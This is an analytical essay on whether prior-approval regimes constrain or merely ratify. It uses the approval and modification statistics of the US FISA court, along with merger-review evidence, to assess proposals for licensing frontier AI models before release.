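# Does prior approval constrain or ratify? Evidence from surveillance warrants for the licensing of frontier AI

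## What is prior approval, and what do AI licensing proposals expect of it?

Prior approval is a rule that an act may not begin until a reviewer outside the applicant's chain of command has authorised it. Governments tend to impose it where a mistake would be hard to undo. Police generally need a judge's warrant to search a house, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the aviation regulator before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, and in many democracies an intelligence service needs permission from a judge or an independent committee to tap a telephone. Since 2023, AI developers, researchers and legislators have proposed versions of this rule, usually called licensing, for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A company would have to satisfy a reviewer before releasing one.

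Frontier AI licensing has almost no track record of its own, whereas judges, commissioners and committees have ruled on surveillance requests for decades. They publish some of their numbers, and inspectors have later checked some of what they approved.

Prior approval means that an actor must wait before acting and that someone else decides whether the act may go ahead. Other kinds of oversight lack one or both of these features, and the AI debate often fails to distinguish them. Under a notification rule, the actor tells an authority what it plans to do and can then go ahead even if the authority objects. In voluntary testing, a company chooses to hand over its model and can ignore the result. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states on its page *Policy* that it already submits systems to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute before deployment.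 Executive Order 14409, the White House's arrangement for reviewing models before release, is also voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*.

Later inspection comes after the act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that belongs mostly in this category, since it would make large developers undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Liability comes later still, when a court makes the company pay for harm that has occurred. It changes conduct beforehand only if the company fears having to pay. Emergency powers are another category. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the AI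 Kill Switch Act, under which the Homeland Security Department could order companies to act against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. Nobody would need the department's permission to release the system.

American merger law falls between notification and approval. Companies planning a large merger must notify the competition agencies and then wait, usually thirty days. If the agencies do nothing, the merger may close, and an agency that wants to stop it has to go to court. By contrast, a judge who never considers a warrant application has in effect refused it. An overworked reviewer therefore makes a warrant system slower but a merger system laxer. Most of the AI proposals resemble merger review or something weaker.

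### One surveillance application, from draft to decision

Suppose an FBI agent suspects that an American is working for a foreign intelligence service, and wants to read that person's email and listen to their phone calls. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs this surveillance.

The agent writes up the facts. Supervisors and FBI lawyers read them, and a lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division turns them into an application, usually going back to the agent with questions. The application must identify the target if known, set out the facts behind the suspicion, name the accounts or telephone lines, and explain how the FBI will limit what it keeps about other people. A federal officer swears to it. A senior national security official, often the FBI Director, certifies that the information sought is foreign intelligence and that ordinary investigative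 techniques could not reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General or one of a few senior deputies must then approve the filing. By this stage the application has passed through several layers of review, all by people who work for the applicant.

It then goes to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which sits in secret and has eleven federal district judges designated by the Chief Justice. The court's rules normally require the government to send a proposed version seven days ahead. The court's lawyers review it, question the government and advise the judge, who can tell the government that the application looks sound, needs more facts, needs a hearing or is likely to fail. The government can then add material, narrow the request or drop it before any final version exists, without the court ever formally refusing it.

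If the judge finds that the application meets the statute's requirements, the judge must issue the order, either as requested or with modifications. An order for an American target lasts up to 90 days, after which the government must apply again. A judge who refuses an application must give written reasons, and the government can appeal to the Court of Review. The government may not begin surveillance without an order. The one important exception is an emergency, when the Attorney General can authorise surveillance to begin but must apply to the court within seven days.

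The legal standard is probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a case about an ordinary search warrant, the US Supreme Court described this as a "fair probability", given all the circumstances, that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The suspicion need not be more likely true than false. Under FISA, the judge must instead find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target is using, or is about to use, the line or account to be monitored.

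European law applies a different standard. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference is provided for by law and "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights interprets this to mean that the interference must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to it. A reviewer applying probable cause mainly checks whether the facts reach a threshold, while one applying necessity and proportionality must also decide whether the benefit justifies the intrusion and whether a less intrusive measure would be enough. An application can therefore fail even when the suspicion is strong. FISA includes a limited version of this test in its certification about ordinary techniques, but for an American target the judge may reject that certification only if it is clearly erroneous.

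No one speaks for the target at any point. Lawyers call this *ex parte*, or one-sided, review because the decision-maker hears only the applicant. Targets are not told of the application because they would change phones. The European Court accepted that reasoning in *Klass v. Germany* (1978), provided that the review procedure itself supplies adequate safeguards. In the United States the main safeguard is a duty of candour, which requires the government to disclose facts that count against its own application. Since 2015 the FISC has also been able to consult a statutory panel of outside lawyers when a case raises a new or significant legal question, but in a routine application about one person the judge hears only from the government.

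One-sidedness also skews appeals. The government can appeal a refusal, but nobody at the hearing has a reason to appeal an approval. The target of the surveillance would have a reason, but doesn't know about the approval unless the government later uses the evidence in a prosecution and gives notice. Higher courts may therefore review a judge's refusals but rarely review approvals.

### What the AI proposals would let a reviewer do

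Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licences. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licences for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

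A 2024 Senate bill came fairly close to prior approval. It would have created an office to test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment, according to *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The bill lapsed with that Congress. Current proposals, which date from September 2025 onwards, do less to make releases wait for approval than the talk of licensing suggests.

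Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known recent case for prior approval in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He argued that transparency rules were no longer enough and that AI regulation should be modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If a model failed to meet high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed".

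The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, gives the details. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their own models, publish a "system card" of results with each significant new release, and publish a wider risk report at least every six months. They would also regularly engage an independent evaluator to publish a critique of the latest risk report. A government agency would read these documents and could seek remedies if they were missing; if the evaluator was unqualified, too close to the company, or short of time and access; or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite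 the safeguards. The remedies range from fines to a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Although the framework borrows language from aviation, it never requires a company to wait for permission. Airlines cannot put a new aircraft type into service until the regulator certifies it. Under Anthropic's design, the system card is due when the model is deployed, and the evaluator's published review concerns a report that may be months old, so a model could reach customers before any outsider had judged it. The framework also offers legislators a choice of limits on the agency. One would make the agency sue instead of imposing remedies itself, with a fast track or provisional measures where catastrophe is imminent. Another, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If that option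 became law and neither the company nor its evaluator had found a significant risk, the agency could not block the model on safety grounds, even if its own scientists disagreed. The framework acknowledges that companies may shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. It still goes further than its nearest rival, a proposal that OpenAI had published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the two; under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator cannot block deployment at all.

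Hawley and Blumenthal's current bill, S. 2938, is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure, and has no revenue test. The developer would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and, on request, hand over the code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make the model work). Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. This differs from a licence because the developer only has to participate. The department would run classified tests, including attacks by expert teams, and give the developer a formal report, but the bill has no pass mark, no power to refuse, no deadline for the report and no appeal. An Energy Secretary might argue that a developer has not participated until its tests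 are finished, and so block deployment until then, but the text does not settle whether that is allowed. The two senators called for licensing outright in 2023, but this bill includes it only as a topic for the department's recommendations to Congress, due within 360 days.

LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that, a year later, the bill's sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

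Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, took a notification approach in July 2026 with the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. Coverage would depend on capability, applying to any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The developer would have to register the model and, at least 21 days before release, give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, including the weights and the software needed to run it. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would work out how to recognise dangerous capabilities, but it would not rule on individual models. The NSA would offer "voluntary security guidance". The penalty clause is strangely drafted, because it punishes failure to give access but counts the fine, at least $100,000 a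 day, by the days a model is on the market without that guidance. A developer in breach would also have seven days to remedy the breach by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. Developers could contest only the decision on whether they need to register.

PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists this bill, S. 5061, as introduced but not advanced. In September, Warner proposed another bill, for an AI Safety Board, that lengthened the period of access before release to 45 days. An objection in the Senate stopped it on 29 September.

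The proposal with the most political weight is a bill that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has been drafting with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It is also the hardest to describe, because the senators had not released the text by 14 September, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending Senate staff comments on a draft. Cruz has said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

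The available accounts of what judges would decide under Cruz's bill come from people close to the talks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would create a duty of care, an obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it considers unsafe, and companies could challenge the block in federal court. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan, adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. It is also unclear whether the government would need a judge's agreement before blocking a model or whether a judge would be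 involved only if a company sued. In either case, the reporting suggests that the judge would hear both the government and the company before deciding whether a release must be stopped, whereas a warrant judge hears only the government before deciding whether surveillance may begin.

By late September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as conceding that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election. Roll Call reported on 7 October that Thune was still working on a bill. President Trump has suggested that existing powers are enough. Any of these bills that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

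| | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | If the reviewer is silent | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA application, for comparison | Government wants to monitor a suspected foreign agent | Sworn application and senior official's certificate | One FISC judge | No surveillance, except in emergencies | Government only, after a refusal |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus revenue or spending | Company's tests and reports, evaluator's review | Agency, or a court if the agency must sue | Release goes ahead | Fast-track judicial review |
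| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Code, data and weights on request; Energy Department tests | Nobody rules on the release | Release goes ahead if the developer is participating | None |
| Warner, S. 5061 | Dangerous capability | Weights and software, 21 days ahead | Nobody rules on the release | Release goes ahead after 21 days | Only over the need to register |
| Cruz–Thune–Klobuchar draft, from press reports | Most advanced models | Proof of reasonable care, government audits | Government, with a role for federal courts | Not known | Federal court |

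Some people want more than this. In September ARI (2026) and many other groups asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-point outline without legislative text. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards, and government and outside testers would check models continuously. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement was still to be worked out. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a watchdog to vet frontier models, patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers.

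A warrant requires the applicant to wait for approval, and none of the three detailed texts in the table would require that of a company. Legislators could add that step, and a government with the power to block releases might come to expect companies to ask first. But a duty to ask does not guarantee that reviewers will ever refuse. A reviewer can refuse an application or approve a modified version, and an applicant can withdraw. Applicants may also drop or improve requests in advance because they expect an objection. This is called anticipatory compliance, and it leaves little trace in any statistic. Review is a constraint when it changes what people do in any of these ways, and ratification when it gives the public only a signature and a delay by approving what the applicant would have done anyway. The case for licensing frontier AI assumes constraint, meaning that reviewers will sometimes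 refuse or reshape a release and that developers will behave differently because of that possibility.

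## What does a high approval rate prove?

Between 1979 and 2012, the FISC refused eleven of the 33,900 requests it received from US government agencies. Many critics infer from such figures that the court is a rubber stamp. *A Rubber Stamp, Not A Court* (2013), a post on the American political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, accepted that judges will grant most warrant requests, but called the FISC's rejection rate "so insanely low" that the oversight might be a sham. The law professor Theodore Ruger had earlier called the government's success rate there "unparalleled in any other American court".

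Officials make mistakes and sometimes overreach, so a high approval rate can suggest that the reviewer is not reading carefully. That inference is sound only if weak applications reach the reviewer and their number does not depend on how strict the reviewer is.

### Why weak applications may never arrive

Conor Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014) argues that a high approval rate does not prove the court is lenient, because the government has little reason to file applications that will fail. Lawyers and intelligence officers spend time on every application, and lawyers who keep losing before the same judges embarrass themselves. After tens of thousands of filings, the government also knows what the judges want, and the court's feedback on drafts removes much of the remaining doubt. If the judges became stricter, the agencies would send stronger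 applications, and the approval rate might hardly change.

Clarke drew on research into ordinary lawsuits. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the cases that reach trial are not a random or representative sample of all disputes. In their model the two sides go to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

*P*ₚ − *P*d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

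*P*ₚ and *P*d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, *C* is their combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the damages at stake. Klerman and Lee give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. A plaintiff who thinks her case sits on the legal borderline puts her chances at 50%. A defendant whose reading of the facts is one standard deviation less favourable to her puts them at 16%, and the 34-point gap makes a trial likely. If both sides think the case is nearly hopeless, the same difference in reading the facts might produce estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, and they will almost certainly settle. The cases that reach trial are therefore mostly close ones. Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of trials, whatever the law required, if both sides had equal stakes and could forecast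 accurately.

An agency that wants a warrant has nobody to settle with, and Clarke points out that it gets nothing if it doesn't file. So it files its clear winners, which would have settled in a lawsuit, and holds back its clear losers. This selection pushes the government's approval rate towards 100%, whereas selection in lawsuits pushes the plaintiff's win rate towards 50%.

Klerman and Lee found strong evidence that selection happens and only modest support for the 50% prediction. In one study they describe, experts read the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. Clarke's argument depends only on selection, the well-supported part of the theory.

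He also found similar results in other one-sided proceedings. Judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, and in one year they approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that let police delay telling the owner. These rates contradict the claim that the FISC's record is unparalleled. Connecticut judges approved 90% of one-sided requests for domestic abuse restraining orders, and the US patent office granted 92% of requests to re-examine a patent. The lower figure for restraining orders fits the theory, since someone seeking protection from a partner has usually not had thousands of chances to learn what a judge expects.

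None of this shows that FISC judges read closely. Clarke concedes that judges may be rubber-stamping the other kinds of request too. He concludes only that the approval rate cannot show whether they are, and that critics should look at what the court approves. The best criticism of the court doesn't depend on the rate. Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money, distrusted the FISC because courts had already diluted constitutional protections in ordinary police cases, and she expected worse where national security was involved.

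### A strict reviewer and a lax one

A simple model shows how little we can learn from the approval rate when applicants adapt. Suppose that possible applications have a strength *s*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reviewer approves an application when *s* is at least *t*. The applicant knows *t* but sees *s* with an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. It files when the value it sees is at least *t*.

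Applicants' errors in the two directions cancel out, so they file a share 1 − *t* of all possible applications. The reviewer refuses only those that fall just short of the threshold but looked good enough to the applicant. When a case falls short by *u*, the applicant files it with probability (0.05 − *u*)/0.1. Integrating this over *u* from 0 to 0.05 gives 0.0125 of all possible applications. The reviewer therefore refuses a share 0.0125/(1 − *t*) of filed applications, for any threshold *t* between 0.05 and 0.95.

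| Reviewer | Threshold *t* | Applicant's largest error | Approval rate | Possible applications never filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.1 | 0.05 | 98.6% | 10% |
| Strict | 0.7 | 0.05 | 95.8% | 70% |
| Strict, with advance feedback | 0.7 | 0.01 | 99.2% | 70% |

The strict reviewer keeps out seven times as many applications as the lax one, yet their approval rates differ by less than three percentage points. Advance feedback reverses the order of these rates by helping applicants judge their cases more accurately. If their largest error is *e*, the refused share becomes (*e*/4)/(1 − *t*), so a strict reviewer who gives such feedback will approve a larger share than a lax reviewer who does not.

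The model also raises a difficulty for Clarke's explanation. With a threshold of 0.5, applicants would have to know the strength of their cases to within a thousandth of the whole scale to receive only eleven refusals in 33,900 applications. No lawyer can do that from experience alone. Either the court's feedback before final filing prevents many refusals, or applicants leave a safety margin, or the court has hardly any threshold. A margin of 0.05 would eliminate refusals, but applicants would then hold back 5% of all possible applications even though the reviewer would have approved them.

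Legal scholars disagree about how much one can still learn from such rates. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argued that selection is only partial, so a change in win rates can still indicate a change in the law. Their later review cites a study of employment discrimination suits, in which plaintiffs' win rate at trial falls during recessions because workers who cannot find another job bring weaker cases. This would not happen if selection were complete. Gelbach (2016) stressed how selection complicates any attempt to measure legal change this way. Lahav and Siegelman, in *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate*, noted that plaintiffs can even win more often after the legal standard has become less favorable to them. The table suggests why both sides are partly right. If applicants' accuracy stays the same, a lower approval rate does indicate a stricter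 reviewer, but outsiders rarely know whether it has stayed the same. Where applications are few, as with frontier AI releases, chance makes the rate even harder to interpret.

### If applicants do not adapt

Now suppose that applicants file every application they consider and don't learn from the reviewer's decisions. A share *b* of applications is flawed. The reviewer catches and refuses a share *d* of the flawed ones and approves all other applications. The reviewer therefore refuses *bd* of all applications, and flawed ones make up *b*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *bd*) of those approved.

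If 20% of applications are flawed and the reviewer catches 10% of the flawed ones, the approval rate is 98% and 18.4% of approvals are flawed. If the reviewer catches 90% of them, the approval rate is 82% and 2.4% of approvals are flawed. In this example, the approval rate distinguishes the careful reviewer from the careless one, as the rubber-stamp argument requires.

But the comparison is valid only because both reviewers face the same share of flawed applications. A 98% approval rate fixes only the product of *b* and *d*. It could also come from a reviewer who catches 90% of the flaws when 2.2% of applications are flawed. In that case, about 0.2% of approvals would be flawed instead of 18.4%. Someone has to look at the applications to tell these two situations apart.

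### Better measures, and how they mislead

The most obvious alternative is to compare drafts with final versions. Reggie Walton (2013), then the FISC's presiding judge, told senators that the official statistics count only final applications and so leave out the many drafts that the government changes or withholds. The result depends heavily on what counts as a change. *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"* (Lin, 2015) cites official figures in which the court modified 34 of 1,588 electronic surveillance requests in 2013, or about 2%. Walton also counted changes made before final filing, and his figure for three months of that year was 24.4%.

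Walton's count left out typing errors, but it combined changes to the information the government supplied with changes to the powers the court granted. A fuller affidavit may leave the surveillance unchanged, whereas a shorter order reduces it. He also acknowledged that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call". The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted by the technology magazine CIO, called the figure "practically useless" without a better sense of what the court was objecting to. Applicants can also inflate the count by asking for more than they need and letting the reviewer trim it. A useful record would therefore show who asked for each change and whether it narrowed what the applicant could do. The record would also need to be preserved. In a 1997 espionage case, a Justice Department lawyer destroyed his file, and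 investigators never found the second of his three drafts.

Counting withdrawals picks up applications that fail without being refused. British merger authorities publish figures for both. Of the mergers they sent for in-depth investigation between April 2010 and March 2019, companies abandoned 19% and the authorities prohibited 8%, according to AlixPartners' *The risk of a Phase 2 reference in UK merger control* (2019). Counting only prohibitions would miss more than two thirds of the deals that failed. Some companies may have given up because they expected conditions that would make the merger pointless, which is a real effect of review. Others may have lost their financing or changed their minds. In surveillance, an agency may drop a request because the suspect has left the country, or withdraw it and file a nearly identical one a week later.

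The time spent on an application limits how closely it can be scrutinised, since nobody can check a long affidavit against its sources in five minutes. But the judge's time alone understates the scrutiny if a staff lawyer has already written an analysis, as happens at the FISC. Elapsed time can overstate it, because an application may wait without anyone examining it more closely. *Interim Report on FBI Oversight in the 107th Congress* (Leahy, Grassley and Specter, 2003) attributed long delays before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to a lack of resources for FISA work at the FBI and the Justice Department. An FBI supervisor told the senators' committee that some surveillance had lapsed only because officials could not finish the renewal papers in time.

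Audits come closest to measuring flawed approvals. Suppose the approval rate is *A* and an audit finds that a share *a* of approved applications is flawed. If every refused application was also flawed, these two figures together give the flawed share of all applications, *b* = 1 − *A*(1 − *a*), and the share of flawed applications the reviewer caught, *d* = (1 − *A*)/*b*. With 98% of applications approved and 18.4% of approvals flawed, *b* is about 20% and *d* about 10%, as in the earlier example.

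The weakness is in what auditors count as a flaw. The Los Angeles Times' *Watchdog finds new problems with FBI wiretap applications* (2020) reported that the Justice Department's inspector general checked whether agents had kept documents to support every factual statement in their FISA applications. This kind of check will catch an unsupported sentence, even a harmless one, but it can miss a damaging omission if the statements the agent did include are all documented. Auditors can instead measure *d* directly by submitting applications they know are bad. The US Government Accountability Office's *Licenses for Dangerous Radioactive Materials (podcast)* (2016) describes how the agency's investigators used fake companies to apply for licences in three states, two of which caught them.

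A change of reviewer or rule offers another test, because applicants need time to adjust. In the first model, suppose a strict reviewer with a threshold of 0.7 unexpectedly replaces a lax one with a threshold of 0.1. The approval rate falls from 98.6% to 33% until applicants learn of the change, then climbs back to 95.8% once they have adapted. An observer who arrives after that sees almost no difference. If a lax reviewer replaces a strict one instead, the approval rate briefly reaches 100% and then the number of applications triples. An observer therefore needs to track both the approval rate and the number of applications, starting before applicants adjust. Even then, other things may have changed. Lahav and Siegelman studied a ten-year fall in plaintiffs' win rate in federal courts, attributed about 60% of it to a different mix of cases, and could not explain the rest.

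### Showing that applicants hold back

Defenders of an approval regime can use the selection argument to explain any approval rate, including 100%. As the Centre for Competition Policy (2017) observed, a perfect merger regime would block nothing, because companies would never propose a harmful merger. But a regime whose officials approved every proposal without reading it would also block nothing. Defenders who say there are no refusals because applicants comply in advance therefore need evidence that applicants do so.

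As Clarke's point about experience implies, an agency that has filed 33,900 applications will have learned what the judges reject, but it will also have learned what they never check. If judges scrutinize legal arguments but take the facts on trust, a rational applicant will put more effort into the arguments than the facts.

Withholding an application does not prove that it fell short of the court's standard, either. In 1997 the FBI wanted to monitor Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, but the Justice Department office that handled FISA applications refused to send the case to the court. *The Draft FISA Application*, by a team the Attorney General later appointed to review the investigation (the AGRT), concluded that the draft established probable cause on its face and should have gone to the court. The office had objected that the evidence on one central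 question did not make the FBI's suspicion "more probable than not", which is more than probable cause requires. The team thought the office's near-perfect record in court suggested that it habitually demanded "PC+", probable cause and a little extra. The FBI's general counsel said he would feel better if the court occasionally rejected an application.

This was the safety margin in the model, and it did stop an application. But the office blocked it for failing a test that the law did not impose, and missed the far worse defect that the draft contained serious misrepresentations of fact about the basis for the whole investigation. The misrepresentations had originated in the Energy Department. On the AGRT's account, a judge who saw only that draft should have approved it.

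Leahy and colleagues found a similar misunderstanding in the FBI's investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui shortly before the September 2001 attacks. Agents in Minneapolis wanted to search his laptop. Officials at FBI headquarters wrongly believed that FISA covered only agents of "recognized" terrorist groups, asked for evidence of a link to one, and never filed an application. The senators also considered whether the FISC had made the FBI timid earlier that year by barring one of its supervisors over inaccurate affidavits. Their evidence was contradictory, but such timidity would have been a real, though unwelcome, effect of the court.

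Some applications are missing from an approval rate because the applicant bypassed the reviewer, and someone who counts only filings could mistake their absence for restraint. After 2001 the Bush administration ran a secret surveillance programme, Stellarwind, that bypassed the FISC, and Judge James Robertson resigned from the court in protest, as the Federal Bar Association (2016) recounts. In a recent example from merger law, the AI chipmaker Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, another chip company, and agreed to hire Groq's key employees instead of buying the company. The two apparently made no merger filing, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), and in March 2026 two senators suggested that Nvidia might have structured the deal to avoid review.

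Competition authorities have tried harder than surveillance courts to measure what they deter. A 2007 survey of lawyers, conducted for Britain's Office of Fair Trading and described by VoxEU, found that companies dropped or altered about five mergers for each one that the authorities blocked or modified. Lawyers who advise on mergers may overstate their own influence. *Wider benefits of competition policy and enforcement*, a literature review by the CMA, Britain's current competition authority, notes that precise estimates are difficult but that the evidence points to deterrence several times larger than the direct effect.

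Stronger evidence comes from a rule change in the United States. In 2001 Congress raised the threshold for notifying the government of a merger from $10 million to $50 million in the acquired company's assets. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared newly exempt mergers between competitors, which might raise prices, with other newly exempt mergers. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply while the others did not, as a chart in the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) shows. A general merger boom would have increased both. The most likely explanation is that companies had previously held back deals they expected the authorities to challenge.

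Few of those missing deals would have appeared as refusals. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*, notes that the authorities seldom block a merger outright, because companies restructure most of the deals that the authorities challenge. Authorities can therefore refuse few deals and still have a strong deterrent effect. But American merger agencies do challenge deals, and companies know it. Wollmann could demonstrate the deterrence only because a rule change ended reviews for some companies and he could observe what they did afterwards.

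## How often does the US foreign intelligence court refuse or change applications?

The US government publishes two counts of how the FISC handles surveillance applications, and they differ widely for 2025. The Justice Department reports that the judges approved every final application for electronic surveillance and changed the orders in about 3% of them. The federal courts' administrative office reports that the judges changed or refused 39% of surveillance and search applications. Both counts can be right because the department starts counting only near the end of the court's procedure.

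### Two counts of the same applications

The government sends the court a draft at least seven days ahead, and may then abandon it or revise it before signing and filing a final version. The department counts only signed applications. The administrative office also counts drafts that the government abandoned after learning that the court would not grant them, and changes made to drafts because of the court's assessment.

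Suppose the FBI proposes to monitor three telephone lines, and the judge doubts that the suspect uses the third. If the FBI drops that line and the judge approves the other two, the Justice Department records an approval without changes, while the Administrative Office of the US Courts records a partial refusal. If the judge doubts all three and the FBI gives up, the administrative office records a full refusal and the department records nothing, since nobody filed a final application. If the FBI finds more evidence about the third line and the judge approves all three, both record an approval without changes, even though the court made the FBI do more work.

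In its letter to Congress for 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counted 254 final applications, of which four sought only a physical search and 250 included a request for electronic surveillance. The government withdrew none of those 250, and the court approved them all but modified eight orders. The letter also includes the administrative office's figures, which show that of 257 proposed applications, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified the orders in 82, refused 15 in part and refused three in full.

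The difference between 257 and 254 equals the number of full refusals, so the government most likely abandoned all three refused applications as drafts. Roughly nine in ten of the 82 modifications must also have come at the draft stage, because the department reported so few in the final applications. The figures for business records, which the FBI can demand from certain companies under a separate part of FISA, show the same contrast. The government filed three applications for these records in 2025. The department reported that the court modified none of the final versions, while the administrative office reported that the court modified all three.

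The two counts have also moved in opposite directions. By the U.S. Department of Justice's count, the court modified the orders in 12% of approved surveillance applications in 2017, 8% in 2022 (23 of 296) and 3% in 2025. In the same years, the administrative office's share of changed or refused applications was 31%, 32% and 39%. The department's figure more likely fell because the court and the government now settle nearly all their disagreements before the final filing than because the court grew more lenient.

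### Eleven years of figures

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish its count. The yearly reports are on the office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* page. The table covers applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both, which make up most of the court's caseload. The last column is a share of the applications the court decided.

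| Year | Applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Refused in part | Refused in full | Changed or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, from 8 June | 857 | 697 | 155 | Included under "modified" | 5 | 19% |
| 2016 | 1,485 | 1,141 | 310 | 26 | 8 | 23% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 353 | 47 | 24 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 | 245 | 40 | 27 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 224 | 37 | 16 | 32% |
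| 2020 | 489 | 334 | 121 | 22 | 12 | 32% |
| 2021 | 391 | 271 | 97 | 20 | 3 | 31% |
| 2022 | 324 | 221 | 80 | 16 | 7 | 32% |
| 2023 | 329 | 243 | 71 | 13 | 1 | 26% |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 | 26% |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 | 39% |

Over the whole period, the court changed or refused 28% of the applications it decided, but it refused only 106 (1.4%) in full. These percentages exclude two applications, one still pending at the end of 2023 and the other at the end of 2024.

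Even the officials who publish these figures have confused them. In a covering letter to Congress for 2018, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2019) said the court had granted 1,318 applications of all kinds without modification. In fact, the court had received 1,318 applications and granted 985 of them without modification.

The rise in 2017 made headlines because it coincided with Donald Trump's first year as president. Full refusals rose from eight to 24 although the government filed fewer applications, and the share changed or refused rose from 23% to 31%. The administrative office used the same definitions in both years, so a change in how it counted does not explain the rise. If the court's decisions were independent of each other, chance would produce a rise this large less than one time in a hundred. But they may not be independent, because the court can raise the same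 objection to several applications that use the same doubtful surveillance technique, or to repeated applications for one suspect, whose surveillance the government has to renew every 90 days.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explained only a few of the cases. In three matters that year, the court told the government it was considering hearing from an outside lawyer, and the government then dropped or altered its request. *In 2017, the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, suggested that officials may have been reluctant to share details of secret techniques even with a lawyer who had a security clearance. But three matters cannot account for a rise of 80 in changed or refused applications.

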